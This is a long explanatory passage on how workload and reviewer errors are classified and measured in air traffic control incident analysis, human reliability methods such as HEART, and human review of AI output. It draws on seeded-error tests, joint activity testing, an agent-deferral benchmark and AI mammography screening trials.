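Regulators who grade workload reason forward, from a hazard to its possible effects. After an incident, investigators reason backward, from an error to the conditions that led to it, so they record workload as a cause. Suppose a controller busy with false alerts from the AI conflict tool lets two aircraft come too close together. The incident report would list the extra workload as a cause of the controller's error, even though the centre's earlier assessment of the tool listed it as an effect of the false alerts.

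An incident's severity score may not show whether workload played a part. EUROCONTROL's guidance *Risk Analysis Tool* (Licu, Grace-Kelly and Cioran, 2009) tells investigators to score severity from how close the aircraft came, how fast they were closing, and how well controllers and pilots kept control. The investigator adds 3 points if the controller detected the conflict late and 5 if she never detected it. The points are the same whether she was overloaded, bored or looking at a faulty display. The guidance has a separate list for contributing factors.

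EUROCONTROL's *Harmonisation of Safety Occurrence Severity and Risk Assessment* (2005) warns that investigators who name a single factor as "the cause" may fail to prevent a similar event. It also cites safety experts who would prioritise the most effective remedies, regardless of which cause seems most important. Reducing workload can therefore be worthwhile even if it was a minor cause.

### Where the error taxonomies put workload

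Investigators need a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories, to count causes across many incidents. Broad categories don't help much. Pounds and Isaac (2002), in *Development of an FAA-EUROCONTROL Technique for the Analysis of Human Error*, cite a 1977 analysis in which 95% of controllers' separation errors at US en-route centres involved attention, judgement or communication. These three categories cover most of what a controller does, and they don't explain why a controller's attention failed.

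Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to investigate US Navy aviation accidents. Its four levels are unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. At the consultancy, approving a faulty draft would be an unsafe act and the specialist's overload a precondition. HFACS has no precondition named "workload", so an investigator would probably record the overload under "adverse mental states" or "physical/mental limitations". If a manager had assigned her more drafts than she could read, that would be unsafe supervision. The firm's decision to buy the tool without adding reviewers would be an organisational influence. An investigator who stops at the precondition may advise the specialist to manage her time better, although only the people above her can change the number of drafts.

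TRACEr is a technique specific to air traffic control for analysing controllers' mental errors. It consists of flowcharts and linked taxonomies, according to *Technique for the Retrospective and Predictive Analysis of Cognitive Errors*. One taxonomy covers performance shaping factors, which are conditions, such as heavy traffic, that make errors more or less likely. Shorrock and Kirwan's *Development and application of a human error identification tool* (2002) describes how analysts used TRACEr to assess proposals for aircraft to fly closer together in unregulated UK airspace. They used it to learn from past errors and to predict new ones.

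Shorrock and Kirwan also worked on EUROCONTROL's technique, HERA, which EUROCONTROL and the FAA later combined with HFACS. *The Human Error in ATM Technique (HERA-JANUS)* (Isaac, Shorrock and colleagues, 2003) describes the combined technique, in which an analyst records the error type (what the controller did or failed to do), the mental mechanism (what went wrong in her mind, and why) and the contextual conditions.

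An analyst can record workload as a mental cause ("information overload" or "memory capacity overload") or as a contextual condition ("excessive traffic load" or high radio workload). The contextual conditions also include underload, a high false alarm rate and suppressed information, so an analyst could record both the nuisance alerts at Guam and the staff's decision to inhibit the warning.

How common workload seems depends on which of these entries a safety manager counts. Isaac and colleagues report that overload accounted for only 7 of the 159 mental causes (about 4%) in 60 incidents from Britain, Sweden and elsewhere. But traffic and airspace was the largest group of contextual conditions, with 73 of 214 (about a third). That group also includes things like airspace design, so the figures don't show how often heavy workload contributed.

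None of the 214 conditions was organisational, although the analysts could have coded the number of qualified controllers or the roster as a condition. They could code only what the original investigators had written down, and it seems more likely that those investigators rarely asked about staffing than that it played no part in any of the 60 incidents.

### Coding one controller's error

One of the British incidents shows how an analyst codes an error. On 21 September 1996, a Boeing 747 was cruising at 31,000 feet near Boulogne under the control of a London sector. A Boeing 767 was approaching at 28,000 feet and should have stayed there, but the controller mistakenly told its pilot to maintain 31,000 feet. She then missed his reply, "up to 310".

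A colleague saw the 767 climbing and warned her. She didn't remember the pilot's first call and believed the aircraft was not yet on her frequency, so at first she did nothing. Her colleague estimated that she called the pilot about 40 seconds after his warning. The aircraft came within 1.1 nautical miles horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

The analysts found five errors and coded each one separately. This is how they coded her failure to act on the warning.

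| Question | Code |
|---|---|
| What did she do or fail to do? | Omission |
| Which mental process failed? | Working memory |
| How did it fail? | She forgot previous actions |
| Why did it fail? | Unknown |
| What task was she doing? | Communicating within the control room |
| What was the error about? | Whether the aircraft was on her radio frequency |
| Which conditions affected her? | High or excessive radio workload; cross-cultural differences in radio communication |
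| What part did the error play? | Contributory |

The analysts recorded workload as a condition but did not record memory overload as the mental cause. This is sensible, because a report can show that she was making many calls but not why she forgot one.

Even the workload code is debatable. The review panel judged that the traffic was not unusually busy for that sector or time of day. But the controller had little experience of the way her team was working. Instead of splitting the sector in two, they had kept it whole, and the colleague she had relieved stayed to support her. Ordinary traffic may have been too much for her in those circumstances.

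The analysts also recorded no contributing condition for her earlier error, when she missed the pilot's reply, although the panel noted that she was already waiting to speak to two other aircraft. It is hard to see why radio workload should count for one error and not the other.

### Disagreement and hindsight

*Validation of the Human Error in ATM (HERA-JANUS) Technique* (Isaac, Lyons and colleagues, 2003) tested whether different people choose the same codes for the same error. In 2000, 27 incident investigators, human-factors specialists and air traffic experts coded errors from real reports. The researchers had already marked the errors, so participants only had to classify them. For each error, the researchers calculated the share of participants who chose the most popular code.

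On average, 69% agreed on which mental process had failed, but only 42% on how it had failed and 38% on why. For contextual conditions, 53% agreed on the broad group and 45% on the specific condition.

People will sometimes agree by chance, so the researchers also calculated kappa, a measure that corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*꜀) ÷ (1 − *P*꜀),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*꜀ the agreement expected by chance. If two coders agree on 60% of cases and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.2. In the 2000 exercise it ranged from 0.13 to 0.30, and was 0.21 for contextual conditions. Isaac and colleagues themselves describe values of 0.40 or less as poor, yet they conclude that agreement was high, partly because the results were statistically significant. Significance here means only that the coders did better than guessing.

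In the technique's defence, many participants had only brief training, whereas the researchers estimate that about five days would be best. Incident reports also often lack the detail needed to explain why someone's memory or attention failed. Both points suggest that coders should use broad categories unless they have interviewed the person involved.

Agreement among coders would not rule out hindsight bias, because they all know how the incident ended. An investigator who knows that a reviewer missed an error may attribute the miss to a busy afternoon, even though the reviewer had many equally busy afternoons without missing anything. Under the HERA-JANUS manual, analysts should record a condition only if it influenced the error, not if it merely restates the error. This helps, but they still judge the influence knowing the outcome.

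Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects to error categories more generally. According to Pounds and Isaac's summary, he argues that using them means treating errors as human shortcomings and labels such as "loss of situation awareness" as explanations. He would instead study how limited resources and competing goals produce patterns of failure. Including contextual conditions partly meets his objection, since analysts can then record excessive traffic as well as a lapse of memory. But analysts recorded no organisational factors in 60 incidents, which suggests that he has a point about how people use such schemes.

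### From a cause to a probability

Human reliability analysis goes a step further and estimates how likely a person is to fail at a task. The analyst starts with a basic probability of error for that type of task and multiplies it by factors for poor conditions. One widely used method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, describe its nine types of task and 38 error-producing conditions. Each condition has a multiplier, which is the most it should raise the probability of error. The formula is

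probability of error = *P*₀ × [(*M*₁ − 1) × *A*₁ + 1] × [(*M*₂ − 1) × *A*₂ + 1] × …,

where *P*₀ is the basic probability, *M* is a condition's multiplier, and *A* is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies. If a condition is absent, its factor is 1 and changes nothing. If it applies fully, its factor equals the multiplier.

The multiplier for shortage of time is 11. Only unfamiliarity with the task, at 17, is higher in a list from UKOPA (2007), an association of British pipeline operators. Boredom has a multiplier of only about 1.4. Suppose a reviewer has a basic error probability of 0.02 and the analyst judges that shortage of time applies at 0.4. The estimate is then

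0.02 × (10 × 0.4 + 1) = 0.10,

or five times the basic probability. If distraction, with a multiplier of 4, also applies at 0.5, its factor is 2.5 and the estimate rises to 0.25.

The result depends heavily on the type of task the analyst chooses. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, gives a basic probability of 0.16 for a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill. That description seems to fit reviewing a technical report. With the same shortage of time and no distraction, the estimate is 0.80. If shortage of time applied fully, the formula would give 1.76, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so the analyst would treat failure as certain.

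The value of *A* is just as open to judgement. In the earlier example, we supposed that the share of errors our reviewer missed rose from 10% to 20% when her time per item fell from 6 minutes to 5. Starting from 10%, HEART gives 20% if the analyst sets *A* at 0.1, but 50% if the analyst sets it at 0.4. The analyst has no rule for converting the loss of one minute in six into either value of *A*.

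Other methods reduce some of this freedom. SPAR-H, developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has eight factors with fixed levels. For example, barely adequate time multiplies the basic probability of error by 10, extra time reduces it, and inadequate time makes failure certain. Inadequate time resembles an occupancy above 100%. The Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA) adapts HEART to air traffic control, with task types and conditions that suit controllers.

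### How far to trust the multipliers

Critics say that much of the evidence behind HEART is old and comes from other kinds of work. UKOPA, for example, describes HEART as a method for the nuclear industry. Bell and Williams reply that it was never specific to nuclear power, and that organisations have used it in healthcare, rail, aviation and elsewhere. They also assessed about 25,000 papers and other sources to check whether the multipliers were still valid. Only 180 papers met their criteria, which included at least ten participants per condition and usable data on errors.

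In their 2016 review, Williams and Bell kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six and added two, distraction and time of day. This is a serious check, though Williams was reviewing his own method. They also kept a multiplier if they found no new evidence against it, so some of the 32 remain largely untested. Even some of the revised multipliers have little evidence behind them. The one for having an unnecessary extra person on a team rests on three studies, one of which looked at driving tests. The review could not have covered people who check drafts from today's language models, so anyone who applies the factor of 11 to them is extrapolating.

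Analysts also multiply the conditions as if they were independent. If interruptions leave a reviewer short of time, an analyst who counts both distraction and shortage of time may count the same lost hour twice. In the worked example, counting both raises the result from 0.10 to 0.25. Analysts can avoid this by including only the dominant condition. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable factors, which keeps the result below 1 but doesn't measure how much the factors overlap.

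According to Bell and Williams, validation studies found that HEART's estimates broadly correlate with known data. This supports using HEART to rank tasks by risk more than it supports trusting a particular probability. The FAA's refusal to quantify crew error in aircraft certification therefore seems reasonable, because the choice between 0.02 and 0.10 could decide whether a design passes. But HEART gives a crew with barely enough time a higher error probability than one with ample time, and certification can't make that distinction.

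### What an AI review team could borrow

A team that reviews AI output could add a workload field to its incident reports. When someone discovers a missed error, the investigator would record how many items were waiting, how long the reviewer spent on the faulty one and how often the tool interrupted her. These figures should come from logs where possible, since people who know about the miss may remember the day as busier than it was. As a separate step, two people should independently judge whether the workload contributed to the miss, then compare answers.

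The team also needs the same figures for a sample of ordinary reviews to judge whether workload was an important cause. If 60% of missed errors occurred on overloaded days, but 60% of all reviews also took place on those days, misses were no more common than on other days.

HEART's multipliers could help the team compare designs before it builds them. Suppose shortage of time would apply at 0.4 under one design and at 0.1 under another. The factors are 5 and 2, so the first design should lead to about 2.5 times as many misses per faulty item. The team doesn't need to know the basic probability, because it is the same for both designs and cancels out. The ranking also doesn't depend on the exact multiplier. If the true value were 6 instead of 11, the ratio would be 2 and the second design would still be better.

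The comparison is less reliable when the designs cause different problems. Suppose one design rushes the reviewer slightly, so that shortage of time applies at 0.2, while the other gives her enough time but interrupts her constantly. The factors are 3 for shortage of time and 4 for distraction, which favours the first design. But if the true multiplier for shortage of time were 21, the first design's factor would be 5 and the second design would be better. When the designs cause different problems, the team should try both with real reviewers instead of relying on the calculation.

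## How workload and error are measured when people oversee AI

A team testing an AI tool with real reviewers needs to measure both how hard the reviewers work and how many errors they miss. Measuring only one can be misleading, because reviewers may find the work easier with the tool but miss more errors, or may work harder and catch as many errors as before for a while.

### Asking reviewers about their workload

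The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, a person rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from 0 (perfect) to 100 (failure), so a high number is bad on every scale.

In the full version, the person also compares the six aspects in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times they pick an aspect becomes its weight.

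| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 80 | 5 |
| Performance | 30 | 3 |
| Effort | 65 | 2 |
| Frustration | 45 | 1 |

The weighted workload score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, divided by 15, which gives 63 in this example. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which is 50 here, so a score means little unless they say which version they used. Researchers have not agreed on a score at which workload becomes dangerous, so NASA-TLX is better for comparing two versions of a job than for deciding whether either is safe.

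When people fill in a workload questionnaire after the work, a single score can hide a short overload. The Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), developed for air traffic controllers, avoids this by asking for a rating during the work, typically every few minutes. The controller presses one of five buttons, from 1 for under-used to 5 for overloaded. If she presses 2 at 27 prompts and 5 at three prompts in a row, her average is only 2.3, but the record shows when she was overloaded. The prompts interrupt the work, and a controller may fail to answer them when she is busiest. Researchers should therefore report missing answers instead of leaving them out of the average.

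### Spare capacity, logs and body signals

A secondary task measures spare capacity, the reviewer's safety margin, more directly than a questionnaire does. Researchers might ask a reviewer to press a key whenever a light comes on, but to put her review work first. If she normally responds in half a second but takes a full second with the new tool, she probably has less attention to spare. However, the light adds work of its own, and some people will watch for it at the expense of the documents. The method also detects only some kinds of load. Someone reading a dense report may still answer a spoken question easily, because listening competes less with reading than a second text would.

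Time per item is easy to collect because most review software already records it. But a short time may mean that the item was easy or that the reviewer was expert or hasty, and a long time may mean that the reviewer took a break. Logs are most useful for finding impossibly fast reviews, such as when someone approves a 50-page report after 40 seconds.

Measurements of review time leave out work done before the review. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described setting limits before they prompted an agent and planning the task with it before it started. A company that timed only the final review would underestimate the work of supervising the agent.

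Researchers can also estimate load from brain activity, heart rate or the eyes. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite laboratory work in which combined signals identified load with better than 90% accuracy. That work required body-worn sensors and eye trackers, which they consider impractical for the submarine crew they want to protect from too many cybersecurity alerts.

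Conklin and colleagues propose estimating a submarine crew's workload from the submarine's own data. For example, the system would assume high load if the crew were tracking more than 15 other vessels or had made three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. An office could do something similar with queue length and interruptions. But because the estimate measures shared conditions, a novice and a veteran on the same shift would get the same score. Conklin and colleagues describe the idea that such data predict worse reviewing as a hypothesis they haven't yet tested.

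### Why felt workload and performance can diverge

Suppose the reviewer who scored 63 stops comparing figures with their sources. Her rating for time pressure falls from 80 to 40, mental demand from 70 to 45, effort from 65 to 35 and frustration from 45 to 20. Her weighted score drops to 37, although she now misses more errors. She still rates her performance at 30, because nobody has told her what she missed.

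A tool that makes a reviewer write her own assessment before it shows its suggestion will probably feel like more work, but it may also help her catch more errors. A manager who chose tools by their NASA-TLX workload scores would reject it.

Workload can also rise while performance stays the same. If the queue grows by a fifth, a conscientious reviewer may skip her breaks and concentrate harder, and her catch rate may stay the same for weeks. Only the workload measures would show that she was running out of spare capacity. A rise in workload therefore deserves attention even when the error figures are steady, and a fall is an improvement only if errors do not increase.

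People also misjudge how much a tool helps them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which developers using AI tools took 19% longer on their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem with confidence. Its 36 participants oversaw an AI agent that wrote code, and they were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. The study therefore distinguishes how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do, and whether their oversight works. Questionnaires measure the first and activity logs the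 second, but a team has to count errors to measure the third.

### What to count

A team needs both the catch rate and the rate of false rejections, which together let it calculate a reviewer's sensitivity and response criterion.

Time to decision matters when an action will soon be irreversible, but the average isn't enough to show whether each decision was made in time. If nine payments wait 5 minutes each and the tenth waits 2 hours, the average is 16.5 minutes, which is within a 30-minute limit even though the tenth payment missed it.

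When the tool makes suggestions, the team should also measure correct overrides, meaning the share of the tool's wrong suggestions that the reviewer rejects. The total number of overrides is much less informative because it includes rejections of sound suggestions. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong, and the reviewer overrides 50. If 30 of those overrides were of sound suggestions, she rejected only 20 of the wrong ones and let the other 30 through. An override should count as fully correct only if what the reviewer does instead is also right.

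All these measures require someone to know which items are faulty. A company could ask experts to re-examine a sample of approved items, but misses are rare. If 5% of items are faulty, and our reviewer catches 90% of those and rejects 5% of the sound ones, about one in 180 approved items is faulty. The experts would have to re-read about 9,000 approved items to find 50 misses, assuming they missed nothing themselves.

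### Seeded errors

Airports measure how often screeners catch threats by planting artificial ones. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one, so airports can't judge screeners by the bombs they find. Threat image projection software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the software shows her whether she found or missed an artificial one. Over months, the results give the airport a catch rate for its screeners, who also get practice at spotting threats.

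A team that reviews AI output can plant known errors to estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, their estimated catch rate is 90%. If they also found 180 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 200, of which they missed 20. This estimate holds only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Errors that got past a reviewer and surfaced later make better seeds than errors that reviewers caught, which are likely to be easier to find.

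Where an error occurs also matters, especially when an agent works through many steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that the original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. This figure is provisional because an AI model did the annotation. Still, a test that put every seeded error in the agent's final answer would be too easy for a reviewer who reads only the end.

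Seeding can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. If it raises the share of faulty items from 1% to 5%, reviewers have good reason to become more suspicious, so the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without the seeds. The team can limit this effect by adding fewer seeds, but it will then wait longer for results.

Each planted error needs a safeguard so that it doesn't reach a client if a reviewer approves it. Planted errors can't measure how often reviewers reject sound work, so the team also needs some items that it knows to be sound.

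If an automatic filter decides which items people see, the seeds should pass through it too. Otherwise the team measures only the errors that reach a reviewer. Conklin and colleagues propose recording everything the AI handles alone and regularly sending some of it to a person. Their main aim is to keep operators from trusting the system too much, but this would also help a team find out what its filter hides.

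### How many seeded errors a test needs

Fifty seeded errors sound like plenty, but if reviewers catch 45 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. To compare two conditions, such as work with and without a tool, the usual approximate formula for the number of seeded errors in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For catch rates of 90% and 85%,

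*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680.

Larger falls are much easier to detect.

| Fall in catch rate | Seeded errors per condition |
|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | About 680 |
| 90% to 80% | About 200 |
| 90% to 70% | About 60 |

A test with only 50 seeded errors per condition would detect a fall from 90% to 85% in the share of errors reviewers catch about 12% of the time. A vendor could run such a test, find "no significant difference" and advertise the tool as safe, even though reviewers missed 50% more errors when using it.

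The formula also assumes that each seeded error is an independent test. In practice some reviewers are better than others, so 34 errors given to one person tell us less than one error given to each of 34 people. If the conditions use different reviewers, the number must be multiplied by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of seeded errors per reviewer and *r* measures how alike one reviewer's results are. With 34 errors each and an *r* of 0.05, the factor is 2.65 and the test needs about 1,800 errors per condition, spread over 53 reviewers. Giving more errors to fewer people doesn't solve this. With 20 reviewers and the same *r*, even an unlimited number of errors would be worth only 400 independent ones.

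Testing the same reviewers with and without the tool helps a great deal, because each person's general skill cancels out. But the tool may still affect some reviewers more than others, and a test with few reviewers can't show how typical they are.

The consultancy's four specialists review 40 drafts a week. If two of these contain a seeded error, collecting 680 errors would take six and a half years for each condition. The firm could detect a fall from 90% to 70% in about 30 weeks per condition. To detect smaller changes, it will have to share a test with other firms or set aside days for specialists to review prepared drafts, though they may be more careful than usual on those days.

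### A test with and without the tool

A fair test gives the same reviewers comparable items with and without the tool. Half of them should start with the tool and half without it, so that practice or tiredness doesn't favour one condition. The test should run at both normal and peak volume. If the tool is likely to increase the number or length of items, the condition with the tool must include that increase. Giving every reviewer a fixed number of items, such as 40, would leave out the extra workload that the test is meant to measure. If items would go out even when nobody has time to read them, the errors in them count as misses.

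The team should also separate cases where the tool is right, wrong or silent. Suppose a test of a flagging tool produced these catch rates.

| | Without the tool | Tool flags the error | Tool is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal volume | 85% | 97% | 70% |
| Peak volume | 78% | 95% | 40% |

If the tool flags 80% of errors, reviewers using it catch about 92% at normal volume and 84% at peak, so it helps at both. If a new type of document arrives and the tool flags only 60% of errors, reviewers using it catch 86% at normal volume, still slightly more than without it. At peak volume they catch 73%, compared with 78% without the tool, but a team that had tested only at normal volume would not see this drop and would keep using the tool.

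The table leaves out cases in which the tool gives wrong advice. The tool may flag a sound item, which tests whether the reviewer will still accept it, or it may identify a real error but recommend a bad correction. The test needs separate items for each case.

Testing 680 seeded errors in each of the table's six cells would take 4,080 errors in total. Most teams can't test that many, but they can start with the cells where they expect the greatest harm. At peak volume, the difference here between a silent tool and no tool (40% against 78%) is so large that a few dozen errors in each condition would probably reveal it.

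### Joint activity testing

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University developed joint activity testing, a method that measures people and AI together when the AI performs well, moderately and badly. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, they tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Most of their earlier tests had 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

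Each participant assessed ten historical intensive-care cases in a simulated remote-monitoring job. Participants saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. The researchers compared four conditions: no AI, an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and both together.

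Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages express the change in ratings as a share of the gap between participants' unaided ratings of emergencies and other cases. For example, if participants rated emergencies 4 points higher without AI, a 100% loss would be a 4-point shift in the wrong direction, which would erase that gap.

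The misleading predictions worsened nurses' performance even in cases they found easy without AI. Adding annotations to a prediction made little difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. In follow-up analyses, participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. The researchers don't attribute the results to laziness or to a conscious decision to leave the work to the AI.

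At the middle of each range (a 60% gain and a 108% loss), the average effect would be zero if about 36% of predictions were misleading. Most tools that hospitals would consider are presumably wrong less often than that, so averaging would make them look good. The three researchers, explaining their method in AI Frontiers, warn against such averaging because it can hide rare but severe failures. A hospital could reasonably reject a tool that slightly improved most assessments but led nurses to overlook a dying patient.

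The study is strong evidence that a tool's accuracy alone doesn't predict how well people will do with it. It is much weaker evidence about workload, because the researchers varied the AI's help and its accuracy but not the number of patients or the time available. Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated their concern instead of deciding whom to treat. A hospital that wanted to know what happens on an understaffed night shift would have to repeat the test with more patients per nurse. Joint activity testing allows for this, but the researchers acknowledge that it is already slow and expensive compared with testing an algorithm alone.

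### Measures proposed for AI agents

Researchers have begun to propose measures that account for the reviewer's limited time. Conklin and colleagues list the catch rate per unit of capacity, the miss rate, the time taken to deal with an alert, and calibrated reliance, which means relying on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. They have not tested any of these measures on operators.

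The measure of capacity could easily mislead on its own. At our desk, the reviewer used to catch 1.8 errors a day in 320 minutes of work, or 0.34 an hour. After the AI tool doubled the number of items and her catch rate fell to 80%, she caught 3.2 errors in 400 minutes, or 0.48 an hour. The number she caught per hour rose by about 40%, although she missed four times as many errors. Dividing her catch rate by her hours shows the decline, from about 17 percentage points an hour to 12. But she could raise this score by rushing. If she halved her time and still caught 60% of errors, she would score 18. Either measure should be reported with the number of missed errors.

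Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure how much human review an agent needs to reach a fixed level of reliability. In their example, an agent audits patient records and states how confident it is in each verdict. Verdicts above a confidence threshold go through automatically and the rest go to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

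where *c* is the share of cases accepted automatically, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that the person gets right. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, ran 16 agents on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose each threshold and the other half to check whether the arrangement reached 76% reliability with 95% confidence.

Two of the agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, had almost the same accuracy on their own (72.8% and 72.5%). But to reach the target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which verdicts were wrong.

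This difference could determine whether reviewers can keep up. Suppose 125 cases arrive a day and our reviewer needs 8 minutes for each one she sees. With Sonnet 5 she gets 37 cases, which take up 74% of her 400 minutes. With GPT-5.4 she gets 49, which take up 98%. In the simple queueing model, the average wait is about 23 minutes with Sonnet 5 and six and a half hours with GPT-5.4, even though the two would score the same on an accuracy benchmark.

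The weak point is *h*, the share of cases that reviewers get right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed it was 90% without having anyone review the cases. They acknowledge this and calculate how far *h* could fall before each arrangement missed the target. The limit is about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If reviewers got only 70% right, reliability would fall to about 80% with Sonnet 5 and 75% with GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 figure is below the target even before allowing for statistical uncertainty.

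The calculation sets *h* at 90% whether a reviewer is busy 74% or 98% of the time, though the busier reviewer may well do worse. Reviewers also see the cases in which the agent was least confident, and these may be harder for people too. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that *h* could depend on which cases are sent for review, but they don't model the effect of load. Under the 90% assumption, people had to review more than 90% of every agent's cases to meet an 85% target. An organisation that responded by sending more cases to the same people might lower *h* and move further from its target.

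The share needing review is also noisy. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on their own, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were correct, but reviewers had to check 61.9% of Qwen's answers and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen had no usable confidence threshold closer to the reliability target, so its setup was more reliable than required and took more of the reviewers' time. Comparing agents at several targets, as the researchers recommend, reduces this problem.

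Chatrath and colleagues have therefore tested how well agents select cases for review, but not how well people review them. An organisation could measure its reviewers' success rate by planting errors among the cases the agent sends them, at the volume it expects them to handle. If the rate is below 90%, the organisation should recalculate the threshold and check whether the reviewers have time for the extra cases.

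## What studies of AI-assisted review have found

In a large Swedish trial, a screening programme used AI to let radiologists skip some mammogram readings. This nearly halved the number of readings they had to do, and they found more cancers. At the software company described earlier, engineers instead used AI to write more code for their colleagues to check. The number of changes per reviewer doubled as engineers adopted AI, and nobody knows whether more defects got through.

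### Mammography: fewer readings and more cancers found

Screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Even so, many programmes require two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas on the image, according to Lund University. The review *Over-detection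 and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single radiologist and that reading workload fell by 44%.

Dropping the second reading explains nearly all of this saving. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. If one radiologist reads 90 of the examinations and two read the other 10, the total is 110, or 45% fewer. But a count of readings doesn't show whether each one took longer or how tired the radiologists became.

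The radiologists did not appear to miss more cancers with AI. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1, which was just short of statistical significance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

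Interval cancers are a better guide to misses. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 and 93 cases. The researchers had decided in advance to consider AI no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The result narrowly met that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

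Sensitivity, which corresponds to the reviewer's catch rate, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. In screening,

sensitivity = cancers found ÷ (cancers found + interval cancers),

so it can rise because radiologists find more cancers or because fewer appear later. If only the interval cancers had changed, sensitivity would have been 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.55), or about 76%. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra cancers that radiologists found at screening. Some of these might never have caused symptoms, and finding them would raise sensitivity without preventing a miss that mattered. The European panel thinks this unlikely to explain the result, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), though Gommers and colleagues report that difference only descriptively.

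MASAI is still the strongest evidence against assuming that AI adds to reviewers' workload or makes them miss more. Studies in Denmark and Germany also challenge that assumption. In the Danish study, reading workload fell by 33.5% with AI, while cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In the German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for more tests. Neither study was randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and detection rates don't include the cancers that radiologists missed.

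Unnecessary recalls can offset some of the work that AI saves in breast cancer screening. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes a British analysis in which using AI as the second reader would have cut 288,616 past readings to 195,983, a fall of 32%. When researchers then tried the AI on 9,266 current cases in London, it at first exceeded the target recall rate. Each unnecessary recall adds tests for the woman and work for the clinic, which a count of screening readings doesn't include.

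### When radiologists have to read the AI's output too

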